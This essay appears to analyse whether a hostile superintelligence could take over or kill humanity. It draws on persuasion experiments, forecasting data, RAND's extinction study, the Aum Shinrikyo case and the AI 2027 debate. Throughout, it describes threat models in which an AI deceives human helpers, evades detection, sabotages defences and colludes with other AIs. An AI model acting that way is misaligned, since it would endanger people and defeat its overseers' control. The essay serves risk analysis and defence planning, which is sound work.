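An AI with few resources could try to persuade people to give it theirs. The best evidence about how persuasive AI is comes from very large experiments on political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of about nine minutes. The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o from March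 2025, moved them by nearly 12 points on average compared with a control group.

Tailoring the arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Telling models to give lots of facts and evidence worked better than any other instruction, including telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

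Part of the effect lasted. A month after talking with GPT-4o, people still showed between 36% and 42% of the original change.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders, which the experiments above did not. It covered four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

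| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 to 14 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement was small enough to be due to chance. None of the 275 human persuaders was reliably better than the AI.

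The AI could write almost 300 words in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it lost its lead and did exactly as well as the coached debaters.

That result may help explain why *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), which combined earlier studies comparing messages by AI with messages by people, found practically no difference in persuasiveness. A short written message gives an AI little chance to use its speed. The individual studies also disagreed widely, and many tested older models.

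### From an opinion to dangerous help

Moving someone 13 points on a political question takes far less persuasion than getting them to commit a serious crime. The volunteers risked nothing by changing their minds, and nobody argued the other side. If the effect faded at the rate measured for GPT-4o, about five points would remain after a month. That might swing a close election, but it would hardly be enough to keep people committed to a conspiracy.

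The last of the 2026 experiments came closer to real behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm at raising real money for Save the Children. This goes against the idea that trained people are already about as persuasive as anyone can be. It doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, because most people who give to a children's charity are glad they did.

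Greater persuasiveness might not help an AI much if it openly asked strangers to help with something dangerous. Suppose it asked a million people, one in 100,000 agreed, and one in a thousand of the others told the police. At these made-up rates, it would have ten helpers and face about a thousand reports. An AI three times as persuasive would have thirty helpers and still face about a thousand reports.

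A hostile superintelligence would do better to hide what it wanted help for. A courier who moves a parcel or a technician who installs a server needs only a normal fee and a believable story. Human fraudsters already recruit people this way, and an AI that can hold a million conversations at once could do it on a far larger scale. The persuasion experiments are weak evidence of how often this would work, because every participant knew which opinion was under discussion.

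### Forecasting and its unknown ceiling

A weaker side can also gain from knowing what will happen next. Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI models with "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. In October 2025, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 (lower is better). Models had already passed the general public and were improving by about 0.016 a year. On that trend, they would match the superforecasters around November 2026, with a margin of error from December 2025 to January 2028. Models have become much more capable since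 then, so the gap may well have closed, but we can't establish that from a projection.

Drawing level with the best people wouldn't show that AI was near the limit of what anyone can predict. If an event really has probability *p* and a forecaster says *q*, the expected Brier score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The first part comes from chance, and no forecaster can reduce it. For an event with an 80% probability it is 0.16, and someone who says 70% instead can expect a slightly worse 0.17. Even a perfect forecaster would therefore score above zero, and nobody knows how far above. If the unavoidable part of the ForecastBench score is 0.07, superforecasters have almost no room to improve, but if it is 0.02, a superintelligence could do far better than they do. The trend has to flatten at some point, because models that reached the superforecasters' score and kept improving at the same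 rate would reach zero five years later.

Several years of model scores better than the human level would help to settle this. If many different models levelled off just past the superforecasters, that would suggest that noise limits every forecaster to about that level, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. If the models' error scores kept falling, that would suggest that human forecasters had been missing things.

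### How the measurements bear on the three views

In odds chess, a large material advantage is not always enough to win. A program on a home computer regularly beats masters after giving up a rook, and it can do so because it was trained on human weaknesses. The same games also support the view that intelligence has limits, since a master given enough extra pieces or time eventually wins. They give little support to the idea of strategies that humans could not conceive of. According to the Leela Chess Zero project, the program won through complicated tactics that masters can usually spot if they have long enough.

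The Go attack gives more support to that idea. Despite millions of practice games, a very strong Go program had a weakness that it didn't detect until it was too late, and there's no obvious reason people shouldn't have such weaknesses too. Still, defenders can take encouragement from the fact that the trick was easy to understand once a computer had found it, and that a much weaker player could use it to beat a stronger one.

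The evidence on persuasion closely fits the view that an AI's speed and numbers would be enough to make it dangerous. The AI used ordinary arguments, and it lost its whole advantage over coached debaters when it was slowed to human speed. No experiment found anything like a hypnotic message, though researchers who tested eight familiar strategies could hardly have found one. People who think humans are already close to the limit of possible skill have their strongest remaining case in forecasting, where the evidence is also least settled.

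## The destructive methods people already have, and what holds people back

Persuasion and good forecasts could help a hostile AI gather money and allies, but to overpower people it would also need weapons, or control of something they can't live without. Nine countries already have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads between them, and several states have run programmes to make chemical and biological weapons. Anyone who thinks an AI could win with known methods has to explain why hostile people haven't done so, given that they have had the same methods for decades.

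### Could known methods kill everyone?

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, May 2025) examines whether an AI could kill the entire human species, leaving aside whether it would want to and excluding lesser catastrophes. It was published by RAND, an American research institute known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, who led the project, writes that the team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. The team then tried to disprove that hypothesis.

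They found no plausible way for an AI to kill everyone with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched every warhead in the world, some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and darkened skies. There are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland, and the fires would put less ash into the air than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs did.

RAND found disease harder to dismiss. Vermeer points out that an illness that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To bring today's population below 5,000, a disease would have to kill about 99.99994% of it. It would also have to infect almost everybody, because if even one person in a hundred escaped infection, about 82 million people would survive however deadly the disease was. RAND therefore saw the main obstacle to extinction as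 communities isolating themselves once they heard about the outbreak. The team could not show that an engineered pandemic was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out.

The third scenario was geoengineering, or deliberate interference with the climate. Warming from carbon dioxide would not kill everyone, since people could move towards the poles, but industry can make gases that trap far more heat and stay in the air for centuries. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the report's finding that releasing such gases is "a true extinction threat" and could falsify the hypothesis. Vermeer estimates that it would take a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's yearly output of plastic. World industry could make that much, but it would be extremely hard to hide. RAND also admits that it isn't clear what an AI would contribute.

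So the hypothesis did not come through intact, even though Vermeer's summary is that killing everyone would be very hard. His team concluded that an AI would need four things, and would fail if it lacked any of them:

1. the objective of causing extinction
2. control of the physical systems that create the threat
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection for long enough
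4. the ability to keep going without people to maintain it

A human group with the same aim would also need the first three. The fourth applies only to an AI, and it matters a great deal.

### A cult with a billion dollars

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, is the closest real case of an organisation with money, patience and a desire to commit mass murder. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that a world war was coming and that his followers would survive it. By the mid-1990s the cult had around 10,000 members in Japan and more in Russia. By some estimates, it was worth as much as a billion dollars. It recruited trained scientists and built its own laboratories. The police were slow to investigate because Japanese law strongly protected religious bodies.

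The cult's biological weapons failed. Members tried several times to release them in and around Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell on one occasion, but as far as anyone knows nobody fell ill.

Its chemical weapons worked better. In June 1994 members released nerve gas in the city of Matsumoto, near the homes of judges hearing a case against the cult, and killed eight people. The police at first suspected a local man whose wife was among the victims. In March 1995 members released nerve gas on underground trains in Tokyo, killing 14 people and injuring thousands.

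On New Year's Day, a newspaper reported that police had found suspicious chemical traces near the cult's compound, and the cult destroyed most of its stock. In March it learned that the police were planning a big raid, so it hastily prepared a new batch and attacked first. The police still carried out the raid two days later.

These two attacks together killed 22 people, after years of work by a rich group with its own chemists. In Norway in 2011, one man with a bomb and guns killed 77 people in a single day. Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of the cult for their 2011 study *Aum Shinrikyo*. They found that its strict hierarchy made it easy to start and fund weapons programmes, but distorted how members developed the weapons and judged the results. They also found the chemical programme more capable than the Tokyo attack suggests. A better-run group with the same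 people might have killed far more, so Aum is only partly reassuring about how hard mass murder is.

### Few people want everyone dead

Most violent groups want something from the society they attack, such as territory, recognition or a change of policy, and they couldn't get it if they killed everyone. Brian Jenkins, a terrorism researcher at RAND, argued in the 1970s that terrorists wanted a large audience more than a large number of victims. He later accepted that some groups had come to want both. Even Shoko Asahara, the leader of Aum Shinrikyo, promised his followers a future on Earth. Governments with enough weapons to destroy a continent have held back because their enemies have them too.

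People who do want to destroy the world are also likely to be bad at it, because the beliefs that lead them to want this tend to get in the way of keeping able colleagues, weighing evidence and running a laboratory. This is hard to measure, but Aum's leaders did spend a lot of money on strange projects because of Asahara's prophecies.

One thing that holds people back is that the few who want everyone dead have rarely had armies, money and good judgment. An unaligned AI would, almost by definition, have both a goal that conflicts with human survival and the ability to pursue it, and the goal need not make it a worse planner. This may be the biggest difference between a hostile AI and hostile people.

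Deterrence might still work on an AI as long as people could destroy it, because it would have something to lose. But deterrence would work less well than it does between governments, because an AI has no cities or families for an enemy to threaten.

### Plots leak and helpers change sides

Suppose a plot needs 100 people for five years, and each of them has a 1% chance per year of telling an outsider. The chance that nobody talks is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. With ten people, it is about 60%. Real conspirators don't decide independently, and people may not believe one who talks, but a plot is clearly harder to keep secret when more people are involved.

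A government can do much better than these figures suggest. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme for well over a decade after signing a treaty that banned such weapons. Tens of thousands of people worked in it, and many knew only their own part. Western governments had suspicions but learned its real extent only when a senior scientist defected in 1989.

Even people who keep a secret may refuse an order. In March 1945 Adolf Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's factories, bridges and power supplies as the Allies advanced. Officials and army officers ignored much of the order, since they and their families would have to live in what was left. To prevent this kind of defection, Aum killed members who tried to leave, as well as a lawyer who was helping members' families, along with his wife and baby son. After the subway attack, a doctor who had taken part confessed,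 and his account greatly helped the police.

Like people, an AI would face this restraint whenever it needed human help, but not for work it could give to copies of itself that shared its goals. Human helpers who didn't know about the plan couldn't betray it, but they could still notice something odd and report it. RAND's third requirement therefore combines two separate abilities that conflict, because each additional helper makes it harder for the AI to stay hidden.

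An AI would be worse off than Aum in one respect. As long as it runs on a company's machines, the company can store every word it produces and later search those records for signs of a plot, whereas the Japanese police could not read what Asahara's lieutenants wrote to each other. This helps only if somebody searches the records and the AI has not learned to make its writing look innocent.

### Hands-on skill

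Written instructions rarely contain everything a person needs to know. Much laboratory work depends on "tacit knowledge", which people get from practice and from watching others. Aum had money, equipment and access to scientific literature, but its biologists still failed.

The best evidence on whether AI lowers this barrier comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with some of the models' safety filters off. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that used a harmless virus and together resembled the work of producing a virus.

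Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%) finished the three core tasks. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27% and 12%. People in both groups said YouTube had helped them most. Over the weeks, those with AI came to think less of its help, while those without it became surer that it would have helped them.

Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. Pooling the results from all the tasks, they estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they got stuck. So the trial is good evidence against a huge benefit to beginners, but little evidence for or against a moderate one.

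It is also evidence about models from mid-2025, which are now well out of date. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 were more accurate. Some participants therefore failed because of bad instructions, which better models can fix, and a lack of hands-on practice explains less of the result than it first seemed to. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue more broadly that people who work on biosecurity rely too much on the inexperience of would-be attackers.

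The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would have made the work harder. But it tested beginners who asked an AI for advice. A hostile AI would give the orders, and it could look for people who already had the skills, although they would be more likely than beginners to realise what they were doing.

A hostile superintelligence might also use machines to do laboratory work. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into an experiment and run the equipment. People still had to build the laboratory, prepare and restock its supplies, step in when equipment failed, and interpret some of the results. An AI can already supply much of the knowledge, but it needs hands-on skill just as human attackers do, and it has to rely on people for that.

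The people who would have to respond disagree about how much this matters. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten RAND exercises in which 119 officials and experts dealt with an imaginary pandemic from an AI-generated virus. The participants' advice depended heavily on whether they saw AI as a "force multiplier" for biological threats or as a "game changer". Either way, they gave the highest priority to better surveillance and early warning, which would also help against an attack by people.

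### Living off the society one attacks

People who wreck an economy can live on stored food and then farm, but a data centre needs constant electricity, and power stations need fuel, spare parts and people to run them. Chips also fail, and somebody has to replace them. Only a few factories make the most advanced chips, using machines that a single Dutch company, ASML, assembles from parts made by thousands of suppliers.

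This restraint would hold back an AI much more than it holds back people. RAND considered an AI that spread a disease and found that, after enough deaths, the infrastructure it depends on "would almost certainly shut down" (quoted in The Sociable). The AI would then be losing its power supply while it still had to find the survivors. Human attackers who wanted everyone dead would have less of this problem, because they would only have to outlive their victims for a while.

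An AI might need much less than a whole economy, though. A modest number of chips with their own solar panels and a store of spares could perhaps run for years, until something broke and nobody was there to fix it. But an AI with long-term goals would eventually need new chips, and making them would take nearly all the kinds of work people now do in mines, chemical plants and factories.

Robots are the obvious way for an AI to stop depending on people, and people have their own reasons to build them. RAND warned in a paper on robotics that millions of robots might one day be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". In a scenario for another set of exercises, RAND imagined an AI that had seized robots and drones as well as the controls of water and power supplies. But an AI that controlled a power station would still need to maintain it, and robots need maintenance too.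 Until robots can repair each other and build their own replacements, an AI that killed everyone would probably not survive.

That gives an AI a strong reason to wait. It also means that people could get some idea of how much protection they have left by counting robots and automated factories. The protection is only against extinction, because an AI that depends on people has a reason to keep them alive and working but no reason to leave them in charge.

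### Taking control without killing everyone

In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation, objects to RAND that once an AI had control, it could kill everyone by any means it liked and take as long as it wanted. Conquerors seldom kill all their subjects. In May 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in 8,000 of the Netherlands' nine million inhabitants, and the country soon surrendered.

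The Observatory is right that takeover would be far easier than extinction. Its example is weaker than the figure suggests, because the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already overrun much of the country and was threatening to bomb Utrecht next. An AI that could destroy a city but had no force on the ground might meet more resistance. A takeover also has to last, and the Germans lost the Netherlands within five years because they had powerful enemies elsewhere. But the occupation does show how a conqueror can use the society it has conquered. Most Dutch civil servants kept working, and the Germans governed largely through them.

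Other small groups have won control of much larger societies in similar ways. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay that collects historical parallels for the dangers of AI, mentions the few thousand Normans and allies who won at Hastings in 1066 and then reorganised England's land, law and church around themselves. It also describes the British East India Company, which arrived as a trading firm, acquired an army and the right to collect taxes, and came to rule large parts of India. The Company ruled Indians even though it depended on them for most of its soldiers.

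For a takeover, then, RAND's fourth requirement largely disappears, since people would still be there to run the power stations. The first largely disappears too, because an AI could want control for almost any purpose. The other two requirements remain, so the AI would still have to control important systems and get human help without being stopped.

The Observatory also objects that RAND studied only three methods, while an AI need not limit itself to those. Vermeer's team did accept that an attacker might combine several methods, and that a much smaller population would be in more danger from the next natural disaster. One of the essay's readers replied that the Observatory should name at least one method that RAND had missed. Adding to the list can't settle a dispute over methods nobody has listed, but the point about takeover doesn't depend on that dispute, and holds even if RAND was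 right about all three methods.

### If the defenders have AI too

RAND mostly imagined an AI attacking the world as it is now, but a superintelligence would more likely appear in a world that AI had already changed. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, describes one such world. American and Chinese companies race to build better AIs, which help build their successors. In the worse of its two endings, the companies and their governments come to trust systems that are secretly unaligned. The most powerful of these, Consensus-1, covers more and more land with factories and solar panels, and by then robots can do the work people used to do. In 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

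In the story, the AI meets all four of RAND's requirements, using robots to meet the hardest one. The weapons are of a familiar kind.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that only one side in the AI 2027 scenario seems to benefit from technological progress. The scenario has AI curing cancer and even ageing by 2029, yet people's defences stay roughly where they are today. Buterin accepted the scenario's dates and its assumption of hostility for the sake of argument, and asked what would happen if both sides had AI.

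He began with disease. He suggests that cleaner indoor air might cut transmission to a quarter, tests that told people within hours that they were infected might cut it to a third, and a simple general boost to the immune system might divide it by 1.5. Together these would reduce transmission by a factor of 4 × 3 × 1.5, or 18. Someone with measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, infects about 15 others in a population with no immunity. With transmission 18 times lower, each case would lead to about 0.8 new ones, so the outbreak would die out. His figures are rough guesses, and multiplying them assumes that the measures don't overlap and that nearly everyone adopts them. An attacker would also look for ways round the measures, though none of them depends on knowing which disease is coming.

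Buterin is similarly hopeful about computer security. If everyone has access to good bug-finding AIs, programmers can use them to find the flaws in their code before they release it. He also wants people to have their own AI that checks what other AIs tell them, as a defense against persuasion. A superintelligent persuader would then face a person whose AI adviser is only slightly less intelligent than the persuader.

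He doesn't expect these defences to give people a clean victory, but he argues that a high chance of an attack partly failing might be enough to deter an AI that was already in a strong position. For this to work, he says, local authorities must control their own physical security, the hostile AI must be unable to disable everybody's defences at once by hacking, and it must not control information so completely that nobody sees a need for defence.

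Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, answered that in this ending nobody ever learns how to make an AI loyal, so there is no friendly second-best AI to fit the air filters. The only systems able to develop the defences are hostile, and they could neglect any that would hinder them. Abram Demski, another AI researcher, made much the same point in the discussion, and added that even thousands of AI companies might end up with similar AIs if they all used similar methods and data. Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that people would build defences in time even if they could. He asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of chatbot-encouraged delusions before the first cases appeared.

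Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might advance, thought that sabotage of this kind would be risky for the AIs. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects, ask human experts for their own 50, and become suspicious if the AI had missed an excellent idea. Kokotajlo replied that outside experts could list the ten best ways to stop OpenAI from gaining unaccountable power, and that the company is quite plausibly doing none of them, yet hardly anyone makes a fuss. He expected a company's staff to have the same trouble telling an evil AI from one that was behaving reasonably but not quite as they would like, so those who grew suspicious could not persuade enough of the others. Davidson's test still seems worth running, since it would take little effort. But it would catch a clumsy saboteur more easily than a careful one, and it would work only if the company's managers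 still had doubts about their AI.

They also disagreed about how large a lead would be decisive. Kokotajlo feared that friendly AIs six months behind would lose. Davidson thought that six months would matter little if it took years to build factories and robots on a large scale. This is the same dispute about physical bottlenecks. Here, slow construction helps the defenders only if they start early, because air filters and sensors also take time to install.

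Lukas Finnveden, another participant, expected that several hostile AIs would join forces against people and divide the gains. Someone else suggested that one of them might do better by siding with people against the rest in return for a large share of the future. Thane Ruthenis objected that people could not enforce such a bargain, and that the AI would break it as soon as people were no longer useful. That is a serious problem, though people would stay useful as long as the AI needed their power stations and factories.

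Kokotajlo agreed with Buterin that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in the story, and that a rival friendly AI could prepare against any particular attack given enough time. He still thought people's prospects would be grim once a company and a government trusted a deceptive superintelligence, because it would be "the superior player" and also be in the stronger position. On that account, people's best chance to resist is about three years before Consensus-1 uses a weapon, when they can still refuse to give it factories, robots and the job of designing their defences.

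## How to weigh known methods against unknown ones

RAND considered three ways an AI could kill everyone. A government that managed to block all three would be safe only if the list had no important gaps, and nobody can check a list for things nobody has thought of. Philosophers of science study a similar problem, which is that scientists can choose only among the theories they have. The philosophers' work can't identify the missing methods, but it helps us judge how likely it is that some are missing.

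### The catch-all hypothesis

Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. To apply it to several rival explanations, a scientist needs a list that covers every possibility, because the probabilities have to add up to one. In a discussion published in 1962 and reprinted as *The “catch-all” factor* (2015), the statistician George Barnard objected that nobody can list every hypothesis that might explain a set of data.

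The philosopher Abner Shimony dealt with this by adding a "catch-all hypothesis", that all the listed explanations are wrong. Salmon's *Rationality and Objectivity in Science* gives the example of 19th-century physicists who argued over whether light consisted of particles or waves. David Brewster had found dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight that had passed through certain gases, and neither theory could explain them. In hindsight, the catch-all was a very strong candidate, because the explanation depended on how atoms work, which physicists began to understand only in the 20th century.

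According to Salmon, Shimony thought the catch-all deserved a fairly high probability, because science is difficult and the right theory is often one that nobody has conceived yet. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, report that Shimony suggested in 1970 not assigning it a number. Salmon thought it even harder to say how probable the evidence would be if the catch-all were true, since that would mean guessing the future history of science. He recommended comparing only the named theories with each other, so that the catch-all drops out of the calculation.

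An example from Wenmackers and Romeijn shows the risk in this. A food inspector tests five dishes from a restaurant. Each dish has a 1% chance of being infected if the kitchen is careful and a 20% chance if it is careless. All five tests are positive. That result is 3.2 million times more likely from a careless kitchen than from a careful one, so an inspector who started out undecided would be more than 99.9999% sure that the kitchen was careless. But even a careless kitchen would produce five infected dishes only about once in 3,000 visits. The inspector then thinks of a third possibility, that the test strips were contaminated, which would make five positive results certain.

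A defender who compares only named attacks has the same problem. The comparison can help a government decide whether to spend more on air filters or on computer security, but it can't show that both together would be enough. Rowbottom makes much the same point about scientific theories in *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives*. Beating the known rivals is no reason to think a theory is close to the truth unless there is also reason to think that no serious rival is missing.

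### What past scientists failed to imagine

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, the philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have usually failed to think of serious rivals to the theories they accepted. Aristotle's account of motion gave way to Descartes's, then to Newton's, then to today's. Each time, the evidence people already had also supported the later theory, but nobody had thought of it. Stanford calls such theories "unconceived alternatives" and concludes that today's scientists are probably missing some too.

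Stanford rests this argument on the historical record. Philosophers can produce a rival to any theory by supposing that powerful beings are manipulating our experience to make the theory look true, but he points out that this casts equal doubt on everything anyone believes. Similarly, any enemy might think of something unexpected, so that possibility alone is no special reason to fear AI. A record of surprises is a better reason. Both the comparison between the 10th and 20th centuries and AI's recent discoveries in mathematics and computer security provide such a record.

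Stanford wrote about theories, and Rowbottom extends the argument to methods, instruments and experiments. At most one of several conflicting theories can be true, so a higher probability for the catch-all means a lower one for the listed theories. But more than one strategy can work, so an AI might be able to win by hacking and also by some method that nobody has imagined.

Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, argues that Stanford's reasoning doesn't provide evidence that theories accepted now have unconceived alternatives. He also discusses the objection that individual scientists can miss an alternative that others in their community think of.

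Sometimes people did think of the alternative and rejected it. *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?* gives the example of the ancient astronomer Ptolemy, who considered whether the Earth might lie away from the centre of the universe and argued from observations that it could not. The equivalent for a defender is an unrecognisable strategy, which somebody might suggest at a planning meeting and everyone else would dismiss. A longer list would not help with that, but it might help to revisit the ideas experts had rejected and ask what would have to be true for each to work.

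A long search that finds nothing should still count for something. Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, works out how much. Let *a* be the probability, before anyone searches, that no such thing exists, and let *f* be the probability that the search would have found it if it did exist. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that no such thing exists is

*a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *f*)).

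If *a* is 0.5, a thorough search that finds nothing (*f* = 0.9) leaves a 9% chance that the thing exists, while a casual one (*f* = 0.2) leaves a 44% chance.

José Luis Ricón, writing on Nintil, applies an informal version of this argument to manipulation. Advertisers and salespeople have had strong financial reasons to discover surprising ways of influencing people. He thinks that the longer a field goes without a breakthrough, the longer it will probably continue without one. That is a good reason to doubt that a simple trick works on most customers, but a much weaker reason to doubt methods that require a million simultaneous conversations, because no salesperson could have tried them.

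### Can anyone test a claim about unknown methods?

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* and Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* both object that Yudkowsky and Soares's book supports an extraordinary claim with thought experiments instead of evidence. The claim that an AI would use unknown methods is especially hard to test, because a proponent can give up any one example, such as nanotechnology, and say that the AI would use something else.

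The usual reply is Vingean uncertainty, the idea that people can predict an outcome without predicting how it will come about. This is reasonable in chess, where anyone can test the prediction that Stockfish will beat them by playing it for an hour. But a contest for control of the world might happen only once, and if people lost, they would learn the result too late to use it.

Smaller contests could provide some evidence in the meantime. Before a hacking exercise, experts could write down every way into the network they could think of and seal the list, then count how many successful attacks used something not on it. People should worry more about unlisted methods if a growing share of attacks fell outside the lists, and less, at least in hacking, if years of exercises with better and better models produced no such attacks. The UK AI Security Institute's hardest network, where models found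 a way through that nobody had planted, comes close to such a test, but a proper one would need the experts' list in advance.

Optimists also appeal to unknown methods, in their case defences. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analysed the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's interview podcast. One guest, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argued that throughout history countermeasures have emerged for every technological breakthrough. His example was a personal AI assistant that would filter out persuasive messages as if they were spam, but his general claim also covers defences that nobody has identified. Any estimate of the danger from unknown attacks should therefore allow for unknown defences too, provided that people could find them in time.

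### An illustrative calculation

Some made-up numbers show how known and unlisted methods combine. Suppose that a hostile superintelligence exists and tries to take over. Let *k* be the chance that known methods would be enough for it to win, and let *u* be the chance that unlisted methods would be enough. People keep control only if both fall short. If *k* and *u* are independent, the chance of a takeover is

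1 − (1 − *k*) × (1 − *u*).

With *k* = 0.5 and *u* = 0.1, this comes to 0.55. Known methods alone would account for 0.5, so unlisted ones add only 0.05. With these values, it would make sense to concentrate on the known methods.

Now suppose people do this successfully and cut *k* to 0.05. The total falls to 0.145. Unlisted methods add 0.095 of that, or about two thirds, although *u* hasn't changed. They add more because they matter only when known methods would fail, and known methods now fail much more often. So known methods could be the main danger today even if unknown methods would be the main danger to a well-defended world.

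Nobody knows the real value of *u*, but it shouldn't be zero. Wenmackers and Romeijn mention a rule that only logical impossibilities should get a probability of zero. Bayes' theorem multiplies the starting probability, so if that is zero, no evidence can raise it.

The division between *k* and *u* also depends on how detailed the list is. Ricón gives the example of Pegasus, a spyware program that could take over a phone. Its makers exploited the phone's software for reading an obscure old image format, using the format's own operations to build a working computer inside that software. This was a known method if the list just says "hacking", but if the list consists of specific flaws, it was an unlisted one that hardly anyone would have thought of. For a defender, the most useful list groups attacks by what would stop them. For example, an official who kept secrets off the phone was protected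 whether or not anyone knew about the flaw.

### If the two chances are linked

*k* and *u* are probably not independent, because a more capable AI would be better at both using known methods and finding new ones. Suppose the AI is equally likely to be strong or weak. If it is strong, *k* is 0.9 and *u* is 0.19. If it is weak, *k* is 0.1 and *u* is 0.01. The averages are still 0.5 and 0.1, but the chance of a takeover is now about 0.51 instead of 0.55. Unlisted methods add only about 0.01, because they mostly work for an AI that could have won without them.

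If defences then cut *k* to a tenth of its value in both cases, the chance of a takeover is about 0.14, almost the same as without the link, and unlisted methods again make up about two thirds of it. This kind of link therefore makes unlisted methods look almost irrelevant while defences are poor, but hardly reduces their importance once defences are good.

However *k* and *u* are linked, the total chance of a takeover is at least the larger of the two and at most their sum. If *u* stays at 0.1, even perfect defences against every known method leave at least a 10% chance.

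Some defences would reduce *u* as well. Cleaner indoor air, for example, would work against both old and new airborne diseases. Companies that make DNA to order screen for dangerous sequences, but Ricón warns that better screening won't be a complete answer, because somebody could design a new sequence. If general defences such as cleaner air halved *u* to 0.05 while *k* was also 0.05, the total would be just under 0.1.

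Blocking known methods could also make an AI look harder for others. If that doubled *u* to 0.2, the total would rise to 0.24. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that blocking one path to disaster reduces the risk from that path, but that nobody can tell how it changes the overall risk without examining the other paths and the weaknesses they share.

### Resilience or prevention

Ricón argues that the odds of an AI winning a conflict with humanity "are not fixed", so people should work on improving them. He wants more investment in biosecurity and computer security, and cooperation between the owners of large data centres. He thinks a good first step would be to play out an attempted takeover in great detail. He argues that this work matters even if AI isn't hostile, because if an unaligned AI could easily take over the world, an obedient one could easily do it for its owner.

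Ivan Vendrov, who reviewed Ricón's essay, compared this to dealing with the risks of self-driving cars by building taller barriers along the motorway. He expected the approach to cost far more than making the AI itself safe. Ricón agreed that it is normally cheaper to make one system safe than to adapt the whole world to it, but answered that some people will also misuse AI deliberately.

Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop anyone from building a superintelligence. Their central claim, which segyges quotes in *counting arguments and ai*, is that if any group anywhere builds one with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. Prevention addresses both *k* and *u*, since a superintelligence that nobody builds can't use any method. But it has to hold everywhere, and Reason objects that it would effectively outlaw promising progress in AI.

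The table uses the same made-up numbers to show how the choice depends on *u*. Defences cut *k* from 0.5 to 0.05. The last column shows how likely prevention would have to be to hold, in a world without the new defences, to reduce the risk as much as the defences do. This assumes that somebody builds a hostile superintelligence whenever prevention fails.

| *u* | Chance of takeover without new defences | Chance with them | Share of the remaining risk that unlisted methods add | Chance of holding that prevention needs |
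|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.06 | 16% | 88% |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.145 | 66% | 74% |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 88% | 39% |

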